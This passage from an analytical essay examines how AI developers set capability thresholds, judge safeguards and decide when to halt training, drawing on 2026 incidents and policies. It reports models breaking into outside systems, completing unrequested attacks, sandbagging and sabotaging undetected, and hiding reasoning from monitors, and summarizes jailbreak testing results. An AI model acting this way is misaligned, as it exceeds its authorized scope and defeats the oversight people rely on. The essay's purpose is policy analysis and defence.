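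When Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, its plan called for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards and published risk reports, but not a halt. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety. The plan for this threshold would also have allowed Anthropic to go ahead in November.

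### What do "significantly" and "meaningful" allow?

Most of the other triggers depend on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful", which doesn't specify how large an effect counts. Suppose a company tests volunteers with basic training on a harmless version of a laboratory task, and 5% succeed without the model and 10% with it. One manager could call the model's help significant because the success rate doubled, while another could say it isn't meaningful because 90% of people still fail.

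Statistical significance would make a poor trigger because it depends on the size of the study as well as on how much the model helps. If the company tested 20 people in each group and found one success without the model and two with it, the difference could easily be chance. With 2,000 people in each group, 100 successes without the model and 200 with it would be overwhelming evidence of a real effect. The success rate rises from 5% to 10% in both studies, but only the larger one would trigger safeguards, so a company that wanted to avoid them could run small studies.

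What a model is compared with matters as much as the size of the effect. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 for its threshold on new weapons. With a fixed date, all the help that AI has added since then counts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft and Amazon look at what a model adds to existing tools, and Microsoft includes models with public weights among those tools. That comparison becomes more lenient every time another company releases a capable model, because the model being assessed then adds less.

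A developer could replace these words with four details: who receives the help, what they must accomplish, what they could have used instead, and how large an increase counts. For example, a model could cross the threshold if people with a science degree complete a specified task at least 3 percentage points more often with the model than with only internet search. Two evaluators with the same data would then agree on the result, and outsiders could estimate what the 3 points imply for risk, although the threshold would still not be a probability of catastrophe.

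### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can wait for proof or assume that it has until tests show otherwise. Companies have made that assumption several times. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, which it called ASL-3 protections. It had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

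OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. After further tests, the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold, so the rule gave 25 days' warning in this case. Acting early also has a downside, since OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

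The rule protects the public against a mistaken measurement, but not against a threshold that is too high. It makes safeguards begin at a lower level of ability, and how much lower depends on how precise the tests are. Suppose the threshold is again 1 percentage point of added success, and a first study estimates a model's effect at 0.4 points, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.2. The range includes 1, so the company adds safeguards. If a larger study then narrows the range to 0.3 to 0.5, the company may remove them, although with two attempts a year the model adds a risk of about 0.8%, or 200 times the example's tolerance.

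Policies that require safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability give developers a good reason to test well, since only convincing evidence can spare them the safeguards. But these policies don't specify how confident the developer must be, and a company that demands 95% confidence will clear more models than one that demands 99.9%. The first version of Anthropic's policy did include a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between a tested model and the next danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with a more general requirement, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

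The burden of proof can change whether a threshold counts as met, even when everyone agrees on the evidence. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the research threshold by July 15, 2026. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, that would have been enough to count the threshold as met. But Anthropic's policy counts it as met only once the company determines that it has been, which it did almost four months later.

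### A scoring of twelve policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each developer a score on every criterion, along with quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

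Anthropic had the highest total score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company using the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, mainly with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
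| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The criteria carry different weights, but the four areas appear to have equal weight. Their combined scores average 53.75%, which rounds to the published overall score of 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable quantitative or qualitative condition. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. For loss of control, companies tended to describe open research questions instead of safeguards.

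These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that scoring involves judgement, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing a tolerance of 1 in 10 per year, which most people would find appalling. Several of the authors also helped develop the framework they score companies against, so a reader who doubts that AI developers should imitate nuclear operators will give the totals less weight. Anthropic's 34% applies to a policy that it completely rewrote two months later.

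Most of these doubts don't affect the low marks for tolerance, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. The table also suggests a reason for the low marks. Companies can copy good governance from other industries, and some have. But even the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 39% on analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because the necessary methods are still being developed.

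### The developers' defence

Developers argue that they can measure what a model can do today, but that nobody can yet measure the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often base probabilities on past rates of component failure. Estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones tend to come from expert opinion. The Forum adds that AI has many uses, that the same abilities can help both medicine and weapons development, and that the main threats often come from people who adapt to the defences.

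In its view, capability thresholds let a company handle this uncertainty with an "if-then" plan. If a model gains a certain ability, the company checks whether its safeguards are good enough before going further. The company doesn't have to protect against abilities that no model has yet, and it has a plan ready if a model gains one. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be needed.

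This is a good reason to give engineers capability thresholds. The worked example also ended with a maximum test score, because nobody could measure the small probabilities behind it.

The difficulty of measuring risk is a weaker reason for leaving out the tolerance, because capabilities are also hard to measure. Anthropic admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. Developers also assess the probabilities they decline to publish. OpenAI evaluates the likelihood of severe harm in deployment, taking its safeguards into account, and Anthropic must analyse the remaining absolute risk in its Risk Reports and explain whether the benefits justify it.

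The Forum also argues that developers shouldn't settle the acceptable balance of risks and benefits alone, because it depends on society's values and requires public discussion. But the public can't easily discuss whether novices should receive "meaningful" help from a chatbot. Next to each threshold, a developer could publish its best estimate of the yearly risk from an unprotected model just below it. That would give people something to judge, even if the estimate ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 50.

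## When are safeguards good enough to release a model?

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer must decide whether the safeguards are strong enough to release the model. Suppose the engineer's company concludes that its model could help people make biological weapons. Her team adds a monitor to the filter and hires outsiders to attack both. In 2,000 hours of attacks, the outsiders find one method that gets past all the safeguards, and the team blocks it within a day. (These details are invented too.) The kind of rule her company has written determines whether she may now recommend release.

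Developers have used or proposed four kinds:

- A stated outcome: the safeguards must reduce the risk far enough. OpenAI's phrase is "sufficiently minimize".
- Required measures: the developer must have everything on a list, as in the ASL-3 standard that Anthropic used until February 2026.
- Measured robustness: attackers may succeed no more often than a stated rate, such as the 1 attempt in 500 in the earlier example.
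- An argued case: the developer must show, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case.

| Test | Evidence that would fail the safeguards | How weak safeguards could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outcome | The remaining risk is higher than the company accepts | The company never says how much it accepts |
| Required measures | Something on the list is missing | Every measure exists, but some work badly |
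| Measured robustness | Testers succeed more often than the limit allows | Real attackers are more skilled or patient than the testers |
| Argued case | A claim that the argument depends on is false | Nobody thought of the pathway that matters |

Because the outsiders succeeded once, the safeguards would fail a robustness rule that allows no successful attacks. They would pass a checklist that requires only attack testing and quick repairs, since the team did both. If the standard were a stated outcome or an argued case, two honest managers could disagree about what the success means.

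### OpenAI's rule from 2023 to 2026

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023), staff used a scorecard to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. They rated each model with and without safeguards, and OpenAI could release it only if every rating with safeguards was medium or below.

Anyone who saw the scorecard could apply that rule, but assigning the ratings took judgement. A rating made with safeguards in place was only as reliable as the testers' efforts to defeat them. A model that refused every plain request could score medium even if a persistent attacker could get much more out of it.

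The April 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. It also separated the assessment of a model's abilities from that of its safeguards, which the old rating had combined. Staff now test abilities on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so a High model stays High however good its safeguards are. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

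The new rule is easier for people inside the company to check. Staff must write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, describes how well they work and assesses the residual risk. They also choose how to measure each safeguard and set a minimum level it must reach, which fully qualifies as an operational limit.

The new rule is harder for outsiders to check. With the old scorecard, they could at least have noticed if OpenAI released a model rated "high". Now a model with its safeguards in place no longer has to reach any published level, and OpenAI may summarize or redact what it discloses about those safeguards.

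As of the end of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework it announced in August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal requirements, leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore judged its most dangerous model to date by the Preparedness Framework's April 2025 test.

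### Anthropic's list of measures

Before Anthropic could release a model that needed ASL-3 protection against misuse, version 2.2 of its policy required it to do seven things:

1. Map the ways in which attackers could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
2. Build several layers of defence.
3. Show by testing that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
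4. Show that it will find and repair new weaknesses quickly.
5. Decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is within the accepted range of risk, and review that evidence regularly.
6. Set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.
7. Document how the model will meet the same criteria when a partner company hosts it.

If Anthropic could not show all this, it had to restrict the model. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one.

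An auditor could check several of these requirements from documents. The testing requirement is harder to check because a footnote leaves open how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have, and what result counts as a pass. Anthropic explained that a sensible pass mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company responds. That is sound because a company that closes gaps within an hour can tolerate more of them than one that takes a week. But Anthropic could have set a combined limit, for example on the total hours per year during which a known method works. It did not, so the fifth requirement comes closest to a true operational limit, and Anthropic could choose the evidence for it.

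Anthropic no longer uses the list to decide whether it may release a model. In version 3.4, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it has moved the general standard of safety into its recommendations for the whole industry. The test in those recommendations is whether a developer can make a "strong argument".

### What the robustness figures measure

Developers and outside testers report robustness in several units that nobody can convert into one another. One is the share of attacks that a model refuses. On OpenAI's collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got an answer fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

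That figure covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse, and it investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. To stay within the 0.2% limit in the earlier example, these layers would have to stop nearly 98% of what the model lets through. This comparison is rough because the collection contains known attacks, while a real attacker can look for a new one.

Another way to measure safeguards is by the time testers need to break them. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described a test of Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to recognise dangerous questions and answers. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the version they tested also refused too many harmless requests to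 be practical.

Anthropic then put a lighter version online for a week in February 2025 and offered rewards for beating it. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

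Those hours measure the effort needed for the first success. A hundred people working full time would put in 3,700 hours within a week, and once one of them publishes a method, the next attacker can use it without repeating the work. The number of hours also depends on the testers' skill and the size of the reward. If nobody claims a reward, the safeguards may be strong, or the people who could beat them may have had better-paid work.

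In its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep these filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which is the closest the policy comes to setting a measured level. Anthropic doesn't say which measurement would decide that. A new filter could block a larger share of known attacks than the old one, yet a team of experts could still break it sooner. Attackers also improve, so a filter that matched the 2025 results against 2025 attacks could give less protection now. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would at least let outsiders compare the severity of what testers find.

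### Building an argument that a model is safe enough

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims that somebody can test. The engineer's top claim might be that releasing the model adds at most 10 in a million to the yearly risk of a biological attack. Under it she could put three claims that OpenAI lists as possible grounds for accepting safeguards against malicious users:

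- Robustness: such people cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Monitoring: if they do get some, the company catches them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trusted access: the people who can use the dangerous functions will not misuse them.

She would support the first claim with attack tests, the second with records of how quickly staff caught testers who posed as customers, and the third with checks on users' identities. A reviewer can then look for the claim with the weakest support. If testers get past the filter, the first claim fails and the case has to depend on monitoring.

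A safety case can use all three other tests. The top claim can be a numerical tolerance, the list of measures can show that nothing is missing, and the robustness figures can serve as evidence. The weakness of a safety case is that the developer chooses the claims, so it can be convincing on every pathway it covers and still leave out the most important one.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The remark was about training, but the difficulty is at least as great at release, when millions of people can use a model in ways its developer never tried.

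Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" but does not prescribe its structure. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects a developer to make a strong case that its safeguards are difficult to get around "reliably" and "sustainably". A jailbreak would refute that case if it kept working after repeated repairs, but not if it worked only for an afternoon. The standard is higher for new types of weapon, where even a well-funded team of experts should be unlikely to beat the safeguards reliably. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

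### Two thresholds, one strength of safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. For a model like this, the July 8 policy splits the decision about chemical and biological weapons into two questions, one for each threshold.

If the model crosses the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic must keep its ASL-3 protections in place. It has applied them to its strongest models since Claude Opus 4, so crossing the threshold no longer changes much. Evidence that the new model's filters were weaker than the old ones would show that Anthropic was breaking the commitment.

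If the model crosses the second threshold, the one for new weapons, Anthropic promises to cover a wider range of uses with protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3. It also promises to identify the most worrying threat pathways and share advice about them with policymakers. Its plan doesn't require stronger safeguards at this threshold; the higher standard appears only in the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic could therefore release such a model without breaking its plan, even if a well-funded team could beat the filters, but it would have to justify the remaining risk in a Risk Report.

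Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons, but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It makes no such forecast for new weapons.

### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI concluded on September 1, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and released it two days later. Several results supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate expert assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

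OpenAI based the rating on its written definition of Critical, and an outside expert could check these results against that definition. The decision to release depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote that it believed they did, and gave evidence about two dangers.

To protect against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more jailbreaks and made it stricter with accounts that looked risky. It also held back the most dangerous functions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features at first. OpenAI's safety case therefore relied less on Astra resisting jailbreaks and more on limiting access to trusted users. That makes the 8.5% of jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse less worrying, but it doesn't show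 how much help an ordinary user could still get.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built tests that give a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of thumb from the worked example, 100 such tests without an attempt would show only that the true rate was below about 3%.

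OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch gives more mixed evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

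These findings weaken the claim that monitoring would catch a misaligned Astra. OpenAI relied more on the claim that Astra was well aligned and would not try to evade monitoring, and pointed out that the evasions came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade. That distinction is reasonable, but the two claims are not independent, because a model that can hide its reasoning can also make its alignment tests less informative.

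An outside test weakened the claim about alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The Institute reported this on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

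OpenAI's temptation test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be right, because the Institute counted completed attacks, and Astra may have completed attacks that Sol would have tried and failed to carry out. The Institute's result also doesn't describe the released product, which has its classifiers switched on. But it does show that a developer can predict little about a model's result on one test of staying within bounds from a zero on another.

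The April 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI may regard that description as the standard, or it may have a more detailed one internally. But the published description again gives only an outcome, so an outsider can't tell what result would have kept Astra from release.

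### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. On November 18, OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

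Outsiders can't tell from that explanation which standard the model missed or by how much. The most likely basis in the framework is "sufficiently minimize", the same phrase under which its predecessor passed, because it also covers harm from a misaligned model. OpenAI lists two relevant claims a developer might make about such a model: it follows instructions that rule out severe harm, and it has shown "sufficiently minimal" signs of behaviour such as deception. A model that often exceeds its authority would undermine the first claim, but the framework doesn't set a rate at which that claim fails.

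The decision is still good evidence that a rule without numbers can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market, even though it could have argued that classifiers and monitors would contain the model. A sceptic might answer that the company was under unusual pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and that the same wording could permit a similar model when there is less pressure.

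A written criterion could settle such cases in advance. For example, OpenAI could require that a model make no unauthorized attempt in 3,000 varied tests, which would show with 95% confidence that the rate in such tests is below 0.1%. The board would have to choose the rate, and the tests would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested. But staff would know before a launch date what the model had to achieve, and the public could see whether a later model had met the same criterion.

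### Can a developer judge its own safeguards?

The company that earns money from a release also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Neither policy requires the company to prove to anyone outside it that its decision is right before it releases a model. A vague standard makes this conflict of interest worse, because nobody can show that the decision-makers violated it.

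OpenAI also changed who assesses risks. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian article that relays the Financial Times, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had specialized in the most extreme risks, in late July 2026. Other teams took over its work on biological and cyber risks. Specialists who work closer to the product may have more influence on it, but no single team now has the job of arguing for caution about all the worst cases. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

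The developers' main reply is to invite outside evaluation. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for outside tests of safeguards only if the company thought them warranted and good testers were available. In August 2026 the company went further and said it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported.

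On November 16, it announced a longer arrangement in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with procedures for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Four organizations will work inside the company with access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
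- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training.

This should make it much harder for a company to overlook or hide a bad result. However, most of the work concerns misaligned models rather than people who misuse released ones. ITPro does not report that the assessors can block a release.

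Anthropic's outside review has a different limitation. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and are free to publish their disagreements. But Anthropic asks them to comment on its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months rather than with each new model, so their comments may come out weeks after customers start using a model. The policy guarantees a full review only if a report both covers models above the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. Anthropic says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

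An independent assessor also needs a standard to apply. Testers can report that a model refuses 91.5% of jailbreaks, or discover that the true figure is 80%, but neither number is a pass or a fail until somebody sets the limit. OpenAI proposed on November 30 that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Astra, which hides its reasoning better than its predecessor did, would be a natural first case, but an assessor could fail it only if developers had agreed how much monitoring is enough.

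## What should stop a training run or the internal use of a model?

By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it has already trained and tested the model, and its staff may have used it for some time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran on internal versions of OpenAI's models that the public could not use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing this to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

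People can also cause harm with a model before its release. Researchers often work with versions that lack the finished product's safeguards, and an employee could misuse one or hand it to a foreign government. Outsiders could also steal a model before release, which would do as much damage as the theft in the worked example. Transformer adds that a misaligned model could quietly distort the experiments its developer relies on.

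Pre-release tests also miss faults. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed how misaligned the models involved in its own incidents were. OpenAI's experience is a good argument for a period of limited internal use, provided someone is ready to end it.

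### What the policies require before release

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI applies its "sufficiently minimize" test during development only to Critical models, whether or not it plans to release them. OpenAI had designated no model Critical before Astra, which took no part in the July break-in, so the test did not apply during development to the models that did. OpenAI's companion document for legal requirements covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

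OpenAI has since set a lower trigger. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. An engineer can apply this rule by comparing her model with a named one, without deciding what "Critical" means.

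Anthropic's written policy has moved in the other direction. The company once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The July version of the policy provides for a halt only in cases that depend on competitors.

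On November 30, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a limit on internal use. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. Staff can easily check whether 14 days have passed, but the rule exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research.

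### The halts of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes a freeze in April and several pauses in the summer. OpenAI's widest halt followed an incident on September 20 and lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, which cited the company's November 18 post. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

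| Date in 2026 | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks arrived faster than staff could vet them | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | New certification of every repaired task | No |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | The break-in | Reinforcement learning for the latest models planned for release | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring | No |
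| August 7 | OpenAI | Possible Critical capability in Astra | Astra work below new security requirements | Varied, with much still on hold on August 18 | Each job meets the requirements | Partly |
| Before August 18 | OpenAI | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical capability | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place | No |
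| After July 30 | Anthropic | Models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for training, with some still on hold on August 31 | New monitoring, and manual review of some tasks | No |
| After September 20 | OpenAI | A model in training gained unauthorized internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Completion of safety and security work | At most partly |
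| November | Anthropic | No incident | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of the next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | No |

The last column rests on what the companies have published, and they may have internal rules that say more.

The Astra halt of August 7 came closest to following a rule written beforehand. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes if-then rules under which a developer delays its work if it needs time to put the required protections in place. OpenAI's framework already named the ability and required safeguards during development. But that requirement applied to a model that had reached Critical, and OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The security requirements that determined which Astra work could continue were also new.

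In September, OpenAI already had a rule for pausing a single activity after a serious alert. That rule would probably have covered the run in which the incident happened. Management chose to extend the halt to all of the company's most capable models, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic presents its summer pauses as decisions to put safety ahead of speed and cites no clause of its policy that required them. Its November delay is even harder to link to a rule. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the standards it requires before training, so the company may have an internal condition for starting. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders saw neither the original date nor the standard, and cannot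 see when training begins. In its October filing, Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the work probably was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

These halts are evidence that managers will stop expensive work even when no rule forces them to. They are weaker evidence that managers will stop in time, because four of the seven came after a model had taken unauthorized action. The same managers could also have judged differently in a year with less public attention.

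### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI holds safety reviews as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. This gives staff a go/no-go criterion for internal use, but the reviewers decide what counts as "sufficient".

OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). This extends the method beyond deployment, the use specified in the definition given by *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training.

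A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the model keeps changing. Evidence that last week's version stayed within its authority may not hold for this week's. The case therefore has to rely less on the model's good behaviour and more on the protections around it, and OpenAI says it makes the same shift. The case also needs an expiry condition. For example, approval could lapse when the model's score on a test of hacking ability rises by 10 points, and the team would then have to make the case again.

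OpenAI set out its plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). Approval of a safety case proves only that a reviewer was satisfied, unless the company says what evidence would have made the reviewer refuse it.

### How quickly must the work stop?

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on November 9, then prevents further output from the model within 35 seconds.

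If staff used all the time available, the model would stop about 61 minutes after monitoring first flagged the problem. The 35 seconds are the smallest part of this delay and begin only when the instruction to stop is given, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

In September, the first steps of the response were faster than the limits required. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face. Responding within an hour of that alert would have been fast enough, but it would be too slow to stop a theft that took 20 minutes.

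A developer could derive the deadline from its risk tolerance. The board in the worked example allowed loss of control 30 in a million per year. Suppose the company expects three real incidents a year, and each hour that one continues adds a 1 in 100,000 chance (10 in a million) of a catastrophe. The average incident may then last at most an hour:

30 in a million ÷ (3 incidents × 10 in a million per hour) = 1 hour

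If the hourly risk were ten times higher, the deadline would be six minutes, which is too short to hold a meeting and probably too short for a person to respond. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has good data for either, but the board can use the calculation to see how much risk it accepts when it approves a deadline. OpenAI has not published a risk tolerance that could be used to derive its half-hour deadlines.

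### The parts of a usable stop condition

Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, described a plan for incidents with released models in which a company defines its triggers in advance and gives staff a written guide to their roles. The same preparation would suit training. The engineer's company might adopt this rule:

- Trigger: monitoring flags an attempt by a model in training to reach a system outside its authorized scope.
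- Deadline: the run stops within 30 minutes of the alert.
- Authority: the safety officer on duty can stop the run without asking anyone.
- Default: the run stops unless the officer has recorded proof that the alert was false. It also stops if monitoring itself is not working.
- Restart test: the security team has removed the cause, and the model makes no such attempt in 300 varied trials.

The trigger has to be an event that staff can observe. Amodei has written that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. A promise that depends on a change of belief gives engineers nothing to check, and the people whose beliefs matter have strong reasons not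 to change them.

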